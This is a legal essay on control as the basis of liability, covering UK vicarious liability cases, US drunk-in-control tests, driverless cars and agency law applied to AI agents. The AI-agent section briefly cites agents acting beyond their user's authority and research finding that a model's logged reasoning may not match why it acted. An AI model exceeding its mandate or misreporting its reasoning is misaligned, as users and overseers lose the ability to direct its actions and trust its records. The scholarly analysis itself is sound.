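Control stopped being the main test because it no longer distinguished employees from other people. Phillips gave the example of employees whose skill nobody else in the company could direct, and Reed gave that of a ship's captain. Both judges concluded that control now means the power to decide what a worker does, not how. This is close to the power to reassign the captain. The Institute clearly had it, because each brother had promised to go wherever his superiors sent him. But nearly every employer has this power, so it rarely decides a case.

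In *Cox*, the prison service argued that it was not running a business and that prisoners, unlike employees, do not choose to work for it. The trial judge agreed that prisoners work for reasons of penal policy. The higher courts gave more weight to the benefit to the prison, which would have had to pay staff or contractors to cook the meals if prisoners earning about £11.55 a week had not done it. In *Armes* (2017), the Supreme Court went further and held a local authority liable for abuse by foster parents, because their care of the child was an integral part of the authority's own child care services.

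The UK Supreme Court stopped this expansion in *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Between 1968 and about 1984, Barclays sent job applicants to a doctor for medical examinations, and 126 people alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. The bank arranged the appointments and supplied the form for his report. The claimants argued that courts should now consider a range of factors and ask whether liability was fair, just and reasonable. The court held that the question is still whether the wrongdoer was in business on his own account. The doctor had other patients and clients, received a fee for each report and could turn work down. Barclays told him what it wanted to know, but companies also give instructions to independent contractors such as window cleaners and auditors.

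The five features are therefore only for doubtful cases. A court need not weigh them if the wrongdoer clearly runs an independent business. The Court of Appeal also decided Burger's claim this way. This makes the test less open-ended than it seemed after *Christian Brothers*, although a judge still has to decide which cases are clear. The trial judges in *Barclays* and *Burger* both found for the victims.

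In doubtful cases, Burrows suggests considering whether the work is paid, how integral it is to the organisation, how far the organisation controls it, who benefits from it, how people are appointed and removed, and whether the role belongs to a hierarchy. On this basis, Sewell's relationship with the Jehovah's Witnesses was akin to employment, although he received neither pay nor expenses. The organisation escaped liability only because the rape was not closely enough connected with his work as an elder.

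### The reasons, and an employee who disobeys

In 1965, Lord Pearce said that vicarious liability had grown from "social convenience and rough justice" and not from any clear principle. *The Supreme Court Examine Vicarious Liability for Rape* (Quarterly Medical Law Review, 2023) considers this description still apt. Judges have nonetheless given four main reasons for holding an employer liable: its control, the risk it created, the benefit it received and its ability to pay. A case in which an employee disobeys an express order tests these reasons well, because the employer seems to have done what it should.

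*Cox* was such a case. A sack of rice had burst, and the catering manager had told the prisoners to stop work while it was cleared up. One of them carried on, tried to get past her with two more sacks and dropped one on her back.

The case is hard to explain if employers are liable because they could have prevented the harm, since the prison's manager had given the right order and the prisoner had ignored it. One answer is that control includes more than giving orders. The prison had selected the man for kitchen work, was responsible for training and supervising him, and could have removed him from the kitchen. That explains why an employer can be liable even when its order was disobeyed, but it requires so little control that the main reason for liability must be something else. Also, if a disobeyed order ruled out liability, an employer could protect itself by issuing a handbook that forbade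 every kind of carelessness.

The creation of risk explains the result better. Anyone who puts a team to work carrying heavy sacks can expect one of them to ignore an instruction sometimes. But this argument may extend liability too far, since Morrisons also created a risk by giving payroll data to an auditor with a grievance. Lord Millett tried to limit the argument in *Lister* by saying that the risk must be one that experience shows to be inherent in the business.

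Judges also disagree about whether creating a risk is part of the legal test. Phillips thought it was, at least in cases of abuse, but that it was not enough by itself. Burrows treats it as a reason behind the law, and he criticised the lower courts in *BXB* for using it to decide whether Sewell was like an employee.

The argument from benefit is that an organisation that gains from people's work should bear the cost of the wrongs they commit in doing it. Burrows calls something close to this the core idea. It fits the case of the disobedient prisoner well, because he was still moving the prison's supplies. It can also cover wrongs that are no use to the employer, such as the abuse in *Lister*, but only if the benefit comes from the job as a whole and not from the wrongful act. In that broad sense, Morrisons benefited from Skelton's work too. The argument can therefore justify holding employers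 liable in general, but a court still needs the close connection test to decide which wrongs they must pay for.

An employee's disobedience does not change the employer's ability to pay, so ability to pay supports liability in *Cox* but would support it equally in *Morrison* and *Barclays*. Reed rejected it as a principle because wealth is no reason to impose liability, and employers take out insurance because they are liable, not the other way round. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* objects that this seems to ignore a passage in which Phillips said that vicarious liability aims to place the loss, where fair, on a defendant who can compensate the victim.

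Burger will get nothing unless a further appeal succeeds, because Risk Solutions no longer exists and had no insurance. Solicitors Journal's *Burger v Risk Solutions* reports that Lord Justice Bean, one of the judges, agreed with the decision but regretted it.

North American lawyers often add deterrence as a reason for liability. In *Bazley v Curry* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada reasoned that liability might make employers more careful in choosing and supervising staff. On this view, the disobeyed order supports liability, because liability gives the employer an incentive to enforce its orders as well as issue them. Reed noted in *Armes* that English judges have not relied on this argument.

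In *When Amazon Drivers Kill*, Cunningham-Parmeter criticizes American courts for tending to ask whether a company had control without asking why control matters. They use much the same control test to decide whether a driver is entitled to overtime pay and whether an injured pedestrian can sue the company, though the two bodies of law have different purposes. This criticism seems fair. If benefit and risk are the main reasons for liability, an employer should not escape it merely because an employee broke an instruction about how to do the job. The case for liability is weaker if the instruction limited the job itself. If the prison had forbidden kitchen workers to drive the delivery van and one had driven it anyway, the connection with kitchen work would have been much weaker.

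### When a hirer pays for a contractor

Hirers are generally not liable for a contractor's wrongs, but there are exceptions. These depend mainly on the hirer's own duties, so the victim does not have to show that the hirer controlled the work.

The broadest exception is the non-delegable duty. People who owe such a duty may get someone else to perform it, but they remain responsible if that person performs it badly. In *Woodland* (2013), the UK Supreme Court applied this exception to a school pupil who had suffered a serious brain injury in a swimming lesson run by contractors. The court accepted that vicarious liability does not extend to genuine contractors, but held that a school's duty to care for its pupils during lessons can be non-delegable.

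Australia has recently made much greater use of non-delegable duties. In *Bird*, its High Court refused to extend vicarious liability beyond employment, which left many victims of abuse by priests unable to claim on that basis. In February 2026, in *AA*, the same court held a Catholic diocese liable for a priest's sexual assault on a child in 1969 because the diocese had owed the child a non-delegable duty. Law and Religion Australia's *Strict liability for abuse committed by non-employees* (2026) explains that the court had to overrule its own earlier decision in *Lepore* to reach this result. Such a duty can now cover deliberate wrongs, including those of people who are not employees. K&L Gates' *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026) adds that the harm must have been reasonably foreseeable and the institution must have assumed responsibility for the child's safety.

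England and Australia thus hold institutions liable in many of the same cases, but on different grounds. In *Armes*, the UK Supreme Court held the local authority vicariously liable for the foster parents but refused to find a non-delegable duty. The Australian approach, which relies on such a duty, helps when control is hard to establish, because a court can ask what the institution undertook to do for the child and need not decide how closely it supervised the priest.

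Regulators can create similar duties. Van Loo, in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (2020), describes how American authorities have ordered Facebook to monitor app developers and told banks to monitor the call centres and debt collectors they use. A company with such a duty may be liable for what those outside firms do even if they are not legally its agents. Van Loo also proposes simplifying the ordinary agency test to focus on whether a company could monitor and punish the other firm.

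Another exception is for inherently dangerous work, such as blasting. In *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934), a company hired photographers to take pictures inside a cinema, and their magnesium flash set fire to a curtain. The English Court of Appeal held the company responsible for the damage because it had commissioned a dangerous operation. Later judges disliked the rule, partly because almost any work is dangerous if done carelessly. In 2008 the Court of Appeal confined it to work that is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take.

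Finally, a hirer may be liable for negligent selection, which is ordinary liability for the hirer's own carelessness in choosing the contractor. A pub that hired a security firm without checking whether the guards had licences might have to compensate a customer they injured, but only if the customer could show that a proper check would have led the pub to choose someone else. A pub that made sensible enquiries would not be liable on this ground, however badly the guards behaved.

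## Who is in control of a vehicle

Many American states punish people not only for driving drunk but also for being in "actual physical control" of a vehicle while drunk. A court may therefore have to decide whether someone in a parked car had enough power over it to deserve a drunk driver's punishment. Unlike a pub that denies controlling a security firm's guards, a drunk person who falls asleep in a parked car may have nobody else to blame. It can still be unclear whether that person controlled the car.

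The offence exists to prevent harm. In *State v. Fitzgerald*, the Florida Second District Court of Appeal said the legislature wanted police to be able to catch the drunken driver "before he strikes". This purpose supports a broad reading of control, but such a reading also punishes people who got into the car to sleep because they had decided not to drive home.

### The driver asleep on Interstate 17

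One morning in September 1992, a police officer found Victor Love's car in the emergency lane of an Arizona highway. The engine was running and the car stood at a slight angle to the road. Love was asleep across the front seats, with his head near the passenger door and his legs under the steering wheel. The officer called to him through the open windows, sounded the siren and shook him. Love sat up and immediately reached for the gearshift. He smelled of alcohol, did badly on the sobriety tests and refused a breath test. The trial court found him guilty and sentenced him to three years' probation, including six months in jail.

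Arizona's lower courts had been applying a two-part rule, which they drew from a 1983 case, *Zavala*. Under this rule, drunk drivers remained in control unless they had both left the road and switched off the ignition. Police had found Zavala asleep in the emergency lane of another highway, hanging partly out of his truck window, with the key in the ignition but the engine off. The state's highest court held that he had given up control before he lost consciousness. It thought that drivers who notice they are impaired should be able to pull over, turn off the engine and sleep without fear of arrest. Love had also left the traffic lanes, but his engine was on, so he was still in control under the lower courts' rule.

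The Supreme Court of Arizona's *State v. Love* (1995) abandoned this rule by three votes to two and ordered a new trial, in which the judge or jury would weigh all the circumstances. The court gave examples of relevant factors:

- whether the engine was running or the ignition was on, where the key was, and whether the headlights were on;
- where in the vehicle the person was, in what position, and whether awake or asleep;
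- where the vehicle had stopped, and whether the driver had pulled off the road voluntarily;
- the time of day, the weather, the heater or air conditioner, the windows, and any explanation the defence offered.

These factors are meant to help decide whether the person was simply using the car as a "stationary shelter" or threatening the public by exercising "present or imminent control over it while impaired". A juror who does not know what to make of a running heater can at least ask whether it makes shelter more likely. Harper complained that Section 220 of the Restatement lists factors without giving a question like this for them to help answer.

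The majority thought the old rule was both too lenient and too harsh. It was too lenient because a drunk person behind the wheel could gain immunity by turning off the engine with a "flick of the wrist", perhaps even as the police car approached. That person could restart the engine a moment later, so the public was hardly any safer. As an example of the rule's harshness, the majority cited *McDougall*, in which a man left a party in February, started his car in a private car park for warmth and fell asleep behind the wheel. The undisputed evidence was that he had not driven and did not intend to, but an appeals court had reinstated his conviction because the engine was on. The majority also doubted that adding more fixed conditions would help, since each one would make the rule harder to state.

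Vice Chief Justice Moeller, who dissented with one colleague, defended the two conditions because both affect a drunk person's capacity to cause harm. Moeller argued that someone in a parked car with the engine running is one step away from driving, "whether the air conditioner is on or off". Heaters, windows and the weather may explain why a person stopped or left the engine on, but they do not show whether that person could pull out into traffic. Moeller also noted that Love tried to drive away as soon as he woke.

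Moeller was right that the majority's list combines two kinds of evidence. The engine, the key and the person's position mainly show how easily the person could have driven off, while the heater, the weather and the explanation show what the person was doing in the car. But the person's purpose also affects the danger. The man in *McDougall* could have driven away as easily as Love could, but was probably less likely to, since he had gone to his car to keep warm and Love had stopped beside a highway. The majority's argument about the key is convincing, although a person can make up a story about needing the heater as easily as they can turn off the ignition.

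The choice of test also matters less because the law punishes drunk driving separately. If prosecutors can show that a person found asleep in a car drove there drunk, they don't need to prove control at the time of the arrest. Love could be convicted on that basis even if a jury decided that he had given up control by the time the officer arrived.

### How other states answer the same question

The Arizona court borrowed its approach from the Supreme Court of Maryland's *Atkinson v. State* (1993). A sheriff's deputy had found Boyce Atkinson drunk in the driver's seat of a Jeep parked on the shoulder of a road, with the keys in the ignition. The Maryland court reasoned that the legislature must have included the word "actual" for a reason, and that it implied current or imminent influence over the car. Because Atkinson was asleep, the Jeep was lawfully parked, and the ignition was off, the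 court found a reasonable doubt and reversed his conviction.

Maryland's list has only six factors and does not mention heaters, windows or the weather. The court considered evidence that the person started the engine, or tried to, as perhaps the strongest factor. Someone who has started it will generally be in control, even if they only wanted to run the heater. There may be exceptions, such as a person asleep on the back seat under a blanket. Location can also be decisive, because someone who has stopped illegally has a duty to move the car. The man in *McDougall* might therefore have lost in Maryland, although Arizona's majority used his case to show why the totality test was needed.

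New Mexico has gone further in the defendant's favour. In *State v. Sims* (2010), the defendant was asleep or passed out behind the wheel in a commercial car park, with his keys on the passenger seat and more than twice the usual legal limit of alcohol on his breath. The lower courts convicted him because he could have woken up, picked up the keys and driven off. One of them saw no coherent reason to distinguish keys in the ignition from keys "millimeters away" on the seat. The state Supreme Court dismissed the charge. It held that prosecutors who rely on actual physical control must prove that the defendant actually exercised control and had a general intent to drive. They don't have to prove intent if witnesses saw the defendant driving drunk.

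The court explained how the law had come to cover people like Sims. An earlier case had allowed prosecutors to rely on physical control against a driver who had obviously just been driving when police found him in a car stopped in the middle of a street. Later courts applied the same words to people who might drive later. The *Sims* court thought this could encourage an unscrupulous drinker to risk the drive home, since sleeping in the car could lead to the same charge.

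*Sims* took its factors from Arizona's jury instructions but used them to decide a different question. The New Mexico Supreme Court's current instruction, *Actual physical control; defined* (2025), adds a factor for whether the vehicle worked. It applies to cases pending or filed on or after 31 December 2025.

Florida, by contrast, requires little more than the ability to drive. Under the standard instruction in *In Re: Standard Jury Instructions in Criminal Cases*, a person has actual physical control if they are in or on the vehicle and can operate it, whether or not they are doing so. In *Fitzgerald*, a lower court had focused on whether prosecutors could prove that the defendant had driven to where an officer found her. The appeals court said that her ability to drive away mattered just as much under the statute. A broken car can be a defence, but prosecutors do not have to start by proving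 that the car works.

The table applies these tests, and two others that *Atkinson* describes, to a drunk person asleep in the driver's seat of a lawfully parked car, with the key in the ignition and the engine off.

| State | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Shelter or threat, in all the circumstances | The judge or jury decides |
| Maryland | The same, with great weight on starting the engine | Not in control, as in *Atkinson* |
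| New Mexico | Actual control and a general intent to drive | Probably not in control |
| Florida | Capability to operate the vehicle | Probably in control |
| Wyoming | Physical ability to start the car and drive away | In control |
| Idaho | In the driver's position with the engine running or the car moving | Not in control |

The Wyoming result comes from a 1985 case about a man unconscious in a car about twenty feet from the highway. Idaho's courts had to decide what "driver's position" meant, even though the state's test, as *Atkinson* reports it, is a statutory definition that looks like a bright-line rule. One court upheld a finding that a man was in that position with his lower half on the driver's side and his upper half across the passenger side. Love had been lying in much the same way with the engine on, so he would probably have lost in Idaho.

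### From driver assistance to driverless cars

All these tests assume that a car needs a person to drive it. *My Car Is My Designated Driver* (Carson, 2021), a student note on Alabama law, explains the six levels of automation that American regulators take from the Society of Automotive Engineers. At level zero, a human does everything. At level one, the car may help with steering or speed, but not both at once. At level two, it can do both, but the driver must still watch the road and perform the remaining tasks. Level two is supervised driver assistance, and it includes Tesla's Autopilot, despite its name.

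A level-three car can handle certain driving tasks by itself, but a human must be ready to take over. A level-four car can do all the driving, although it may work only in particular areas or conditions. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a driver, are at this level. A level-five car could drive anywhere a human could and might have no steering wheel or pedals.

For a control test, the most important difference between levels of driving automation is whether they need a human. With supervised assistance, the driver's job changes from steering to watching the system and correcting it. A driver who falls asleep has stopped doing that job, while a passenger asleep in a robotaxi never had it.

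Carson argues that even an occupant of a fully autonomous (level-five) car might be guilty of drink-driving under Alabama law. Alabama's courts weigh all the circumstances, but they have described control as the exclusive physical power, and present ability, to operate or move a vehicle or direct its use. Suppose someone sets the destination while sober, returns drunk and sits in the back. Carson thinks this person might still be in control if the ride will not start without them, or if they can override the route. A breath-testing device could disable the override for anyone who has drunk too much, but Carson would prefer to exempt occupants of fully autonomous personal cars from drink-driving law.

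This reading gives much weight to an unused power. It resembles the rule that an employer who never gives orders may still have a right to control, but the purpose is different. An employer's unused power can matter because the employer might have prevented the harm, whereas a drunk passenger who leaves the override alone is probably doing the safest thing available.

### "The car was driving"

Drivers blamed automatic systems long before Autopilot. In *State v. Packin* (1969), a New Jersey driver accused of speeding blamed the cruise control, and in *State v. Baker* (1977), a Kansas driver said his had stuck. Both lost because the courts treated switching on the device as the driver's own choice. Anyone who handed part of the driving to a machine still counted as the driver.

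Prosecutors have taken a similar view of newer systems. Carson cites a man arrested for drunk driving in 2018 after officers found him asleep in a moving Tesla, apparently with Autopilot on. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in the Los Angeles area, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. The driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver Uber employed to supervise the car later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Both fatal cases ended in pleas, so neither produced a ruling on who was driving.

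Control may also pass from the system to the driver within seconds, because the driver can override the system with a pedal. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents in the United States, found that a driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The Tesla crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. On that evidence, the driver had the power to direct the car and was using it, even if he or she was confused about what the car was doing.

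Civil courts can divide responsibility among several parties, so they have less need to identify a single driver. The best-known example is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

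Tesla argued that McGee had caused the crash, a defence that had worked before. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company. But in *Benavides* the victims were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that in August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant because he had settled with the victims.

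The plaintiffs criticised Tesla's design and the misleading name "Autopilot". They said that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using the system on roads it was not designed for and checked more carefully that drivers were paying attention, and that the car should have braked for hazards outside its lane. These arguments are compatible with McGee having been in control at the moment of impact, because they concern choices Tesla had made years earlier about when the system would run and what it would let a driver do.

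Marquette Law School points out that if McGee had sued Tesla himself, he would have recovered nothing in most states because the jury found him 67% at fault. In the actual case, Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Most of the $243 million therefore reflects the jury's view of Tesla's conduct, so it would be misleading to treat the total as what Tesla owed for having one-third of the control.

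The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that McGee was steering with one hand and accelerating, and so had overridden the car's assistance features. It adds that ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect the safeguards the plaintiffs wanted, and that no car on sale at the time would have prevented the crash. The first argument is the most relevant to control. If it is correct, McGee was controlling the car when it hit the Tahoe, but that does not establish whether a better design would have kept his eyes on the road.

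The appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems failed in committee that March, although its sponsor can reintroduce it.

Juries have had few chances to consider the same problem since, because Tesla tends to settle. In September 2026 it settled a claim over a 2023 California crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine at about 70 miles per hour, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the judge in that case had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. The *Benavides* percentages therefore come from one jury in one case, and other juries might divide the blame differently.

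### Laws that name the responsible party

A legislature can avoid much of this argument by deciding in advance who counts as the driver. Several American states have done so for self-driving vehicles, but they have chosen different people.

Alabama's law covers commercial trucks with remote drivers. Carson explains that the remote driver counts as the operator under traffic law and could face a drink-driving charge in Alabama even while sitting in another state. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, whether or not the owner is in the car. Another Texas law, passed in 2025, requires companies to have state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. That requirement began to apply in 2026.

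Florida's law, in its 2019 version, treats the automated driving system as the operator while it is engaged. A passenger is then not the operator, but it is harder to impose a fine because the system has no money and no legal personality. California has dealt with this problem more directly through a law that took effect in July 2026, which lets police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer.

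These laws mainly decide who answers for traffic offences. The Texas rule is expressly limited to that purpose, so an injured person may still have to show that somebody was negligent or that the car was defective. The laws also do not apply to supervised driver assistance (level two), where the human is still the driver. A Tesla driver in Texas therefore cannot avoid a ticket by pointing to Autopilot.

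Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains a more complete scheme, based largely on recommendations from the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart. The government must first authorise a car as self-driving. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, then takes responsibility for how the car drives when the automated feature is on. Because authorisation is decisive, a court need not work out from the circumstances of a journey whether the car could drive itself.

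Some authorised cars will still need a person who can take over. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge, meaning someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so while the feature is engaged. If the car runs a red light, the user-in-charge is generally not guilty of the offence. But the car may issue a transition demand, a warning that the person must take over within a set time. Once that time has passed, the person is again responsible for the driving.

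In other respects the law still treats the user-in-charge as the driver. That person must arrange insurance and be fit to drive, so the immunity does not allow them to travel drunk. The scheme therefore divides duties that an ordinary driver holds together, making the company responsible for driving well while the human must still be ready to drive.

For journeys that need no user-in-charge, such as robotaxi rides, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle and deal with problems such as breakdowns. The passengers have no driving responsibilities. The Act also restricts marketing that could make people believe a car with ordinary driver assistance drives itself, a concern also raised about the name "Autopilot".

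The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it planned to allow pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Until the authorisation scheme is operating, a British driver who naps with driver assistance on cannot claim a user-in-charge's immunity.

### A sleeping driver and a robotaxi passenger

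Suppose two drunk people are travelling along the same Arizona highway. One is asleep behind the wheel of a car with supervised driver assistance. The other is in the back of a robotaxi that has no human driver but has a button that makes it stop. The *Love* factors produce some odd results when applied to these two cases.

| Factor in *Love* | Sleeping driver | Robotaxi passenger |
|---|---|---|
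| Engine or ignition | On | On |
| Key | In the car or on the driver's phone | None, though an app may start the ride |
| Position | Driver's seat | Back seat |
| Awake or asleep | Asleep, so nobody is supervising | Makes no difference to the driving |
| Location | Traffic lane | Traffic lane |
| Pulled off the road voluntarily | No | No, but can press the button |
| Heater, windows, weather | Little relevance | Little relevance |
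| Explanation | "The car was driving" | "I was only a passenger" |

The sleeping driver has almost no defence. Prosecutors would probably not need to prove physical control, because the driver set off in a car that needed a human driver and is now travelling in it. If they did rely on physical control, the running engine and the driver's presence in the driver's seat would support their case. The driver could not claim to be using the car as a stationary shelter, because it is moving at highway speed. In New Mexico, the decision to set off would be good evidence of an intent to drive.

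Sleep counted in Atkinson's favour because a person asleep in a parked car is less likely to drive off. Under driver assistance, sleep increases the danger because it removes the only person who could correct the system's mistakes. A jury would therefore be wrong to treat it as a point for the defence, as it often is in parked-car cases.

A harder case could arise with driver-assistance systems that slow down and stop if the driver ignores repeated warnings. An officer might then find a car on the shoulder with its hazard lights on, its engine running and a drunk person asleep at the wheel, much as the officer did in *Love*. The car's position would suggest that the driver had pulled over to sleep, although the software had stopped the car. The vehicle's data could show this, and that the person had been driving drunk beforehand. Without the data, several factors would be misleading.

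The robotaxi passenger should normally be innocent, but the factors do not make this as obvious as they should. The engine and the car's location count against the passenger just as they do against the sleeping driver. The most helpful listed factor is the passenger's position in the back seat, which matters only because a back seat usually has no driving controls. The list omits the important fact that the car does not need a human driver. A judge could still consider it, because the *Love* court said its list was incomplete.

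The stop button is a more serious complication because *Atkinson* used a dictionary definition of control as "restraining or directing influence", and a passenger who can stop a car can restrain it. Choosing the destination might also count as directing it. Read literally, the definition therefore gives the passenger some control. But a passenger in an ordinary taxi can also choose the destination and ask the driver to pull over, and people don't regard a drunk taxi passenger as drink-driving.

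The better approach is to consider what the button does. If it makes the car stop somewhere safe, a drunk passenger can do little harm with it. If it makes the car brake at once in a fast lane, the passenger has a dangerous power, but redesigning the button should come before prosecuting someone who has not pressed it. A passenger who climbs into the front seat and grabs a working steering wheel is different, because that person is trying to drive.

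The state tests mostly support this result. In New Mexico, a passenger who only wants to be taken home has no intent to drive. Florida's capability requirement is less clear, because "operate" could include starting the ride from an app, but the state designates the automated system as the operator, which suggests that the passenger is not. Carson reports that Australia's National Transport Commission proposed in 2018 to remove any doubt by exempting passengers in dedicated automated vehicles from drink-driving offences, on the grounds that they are not driving.

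## Whether the right to control carries over to AI agents

The *Love* factors led to an unclear answer about the robotaxi passenger because Arizona's judges chose them for cars that need a driver. Factors from employment law could similarly mislead a court, since judges developed them for workers who can refuse a job, ask for more money or find another client. Some legal scholars still think the law of principals and human agents is a good starting point, because it has long dealt with people who delegate a task and leave the details to someone else.

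The argument for carrying the right to control over to AI agents runs as follows:

1. The law attributes an act to whoever controls, or has the right to control, how it is done.
2. That control shows in facts a court can observe, such as who gives the instructions and who can end the work.
3. When someone delegates a task to an AI agent, there are matching facts.
4. A court can therefore use a list of such facts to decide whose act it was.

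Even for human workers, control only helps to establish a relationship, and a court must then ask whether the act fell within the worker's authority or job before attributing it to the employer. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant told only that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although the postal service would have cost $75. The employer's right to choose the courier does not settle who bears the cost. The assistant had implied authority if it was reasonable to believe that the employer would agree to the expense, which is likely given the hurry.

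Software makes this step harder. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Someone who asks for groceries presumably wants a sensible price, but during a bird flu outbreak an expensive dozen may be better than none. A court cannot usefully ask what the bot reasonably believed, but it could ask what a sensible human assistant would have believed. The answer depends on the request and the circumstances much more than on the user's right to control the bot.

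The premise about observable facts looks stronger for software than for people. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that developers can design AI agents to automatically keep detailed records of their activities, so a court might see every instruction and approval. These records are less reliable evidence of why an AI agent acted. Cheong, Hua and colleagues collect evidence in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that a model's written reasoning can be a plausible story with little connection to how it reached its answer. Alice's assistant logged that it considered consulting her and decided not to because she would be asleep, but that log is weaker evidence of why it didn't consult her than it looks.

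A user's abilities also match those of a human agent's principal, at least on the surface. According to a comment in the third Restatement of Agency, which Desai and Riedl quote, a right of control presupposes that the principal can assess the human agent's performance, give instructions and revoke the agent's authority. A user can read an AI agent's results, type a new instruction and stop using the product. The main objections to the argument concern whether these abilities have the same significance when the agent is a program.

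### A program cannot consent

An agency relationship needs two persons, one of whom agrees to act for the other. The third Restatement states that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt describes this as the apparent consensus but notes that "at present" leaves room for a different rule later. The Restatement cites only one article in support and ignores earlier scholars who disagreed, such as John Fischer, who argued in 1997 that the law should treat a computer like a human agent if a principal uses it like one.

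Kolt suggests reconciling the two camps by treating agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for applying agency law becomes stronger as AI agents become more autonomous. But Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, thinks agency law stops being useful when their autonomy increases. A principal is not liable for acts beyond a human agent's actual or apparent authority, because the human agent is then responsible. If an AI agent exceeded its authority, the same rule would release the principal and leave the victim with only a claim against software, a problem the compromise does not resolve.

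Desai and Riedl accept that software cannot consent and add that it does not fear penalties as a person does. They think treating software as a human agent is dangerous because companies could then avoid responsibility by presenting it as a separate person, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

But if an AI agent is an instrument, a court can attribute its acts to a person without finding any agreement between them, just as someone who swings a hammer is responsible for the blow without the hammer's consent. The Restatement's phrase, however, does not identify that person. Air Canada plainly used its chatbot, but when a traveller asks a company's assistant to book a hotel, both the traveller and the company are using it.

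In Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, Dean Ball proposes a "tool-based agency law framework" that would make users responsible for what their AI agents do, including crimes committed on the users' behalf, unless the model wildly exceeded the scope of its "employment". The user agreement, the system instructions and the user's own requests would define that scope. An AI agent that kidnapped an airline executive's son to get a plane ticket would clearly exceed it. A booking on the wrong date would be harder to classify, and Ball says only that it depends. Because nobody can foresee every complication, he would rather let courts work through disputes one at a time, as they have for centuries with human workers.

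This proposal, which Ball calls speculative, fits cases where an AI agent does roughly what the user asked. Its weakness is that companies write two of the three documents that define the scope. Company Y's terms, for example, made Alice responsible for whatever her assistant did, and a court that relied heavily on such terms would let the company decide when it had to pay. Ball partly anticipates this problem by suggesting that system instructions may count only if the user knew about them.

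Treating the company that runs the software as the user's legal agent also avoids the problem of consent. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, an earlier draft of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, describes a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. The author is the principal, LitAI is the legal agent, and LitAI takes full responsibility for its software. The software cannot be LitAI's subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's. By contrast, someone who tells Alaska Airlines' AI agent to find a flight for under $300 is at best a third party dealing with the airline.

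LitAI can consent, so this reading meets the Restatement's consent requirement. It works best for companies that offer to represent people, since an ordinary software company may have agreed only to supply a tool. The author must also have some right to control LitAI, and being able to type requests into its software may not be enough.

### A power that is always present

The right to control helps courts distinguish between human workers because some workers keep that right for themselves. Reid decided when to work on the statue and whom to hire as an assistant, and CCNV could not overrule him. An AI agent has no such rights. The user can always give it another instruction or stop using it, the deployer can withdraw its permissions, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off access. Since all of them have a right to control the agent, asking whether each had that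 right doesn't help a court decide which of them controlled the action.

Judges have met this problem before, which is partly why neither *Reid* nor the recent English cases made such a widely shared power decisive.

One reply is to ask more precisely who could control the manner and means of the work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the AI agent has. (Chris Reed is a law professor in London, not the judge in *Cox*.) A user who sets only the goal does not control the means, but could often have written more detailed instructions. The bakery owner who never told the driver which route to take still had a right to control the driver. The result depends on whether a court treats the missing instructions as a power the user kept but did not use, or as evidence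 that the user had handed that power over.

Asking about the particular mistake is more useful. In *Mersey Docks*, the House of Lords considered who could tell the crane driver how to do the negligent act, which was clearer than who controlled the driver in general. For the Naples booking, the traveller could have written "Italy", the deployer could have required confirmation before any nonrefundable payment, and the developer probably knew nothing about the trip. These differences can help a court choose between the parties. But the court is then asking who could have prevented a specific mistake, not whether someone had a general right to control a worker.

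### Rewarding whoever supervises least

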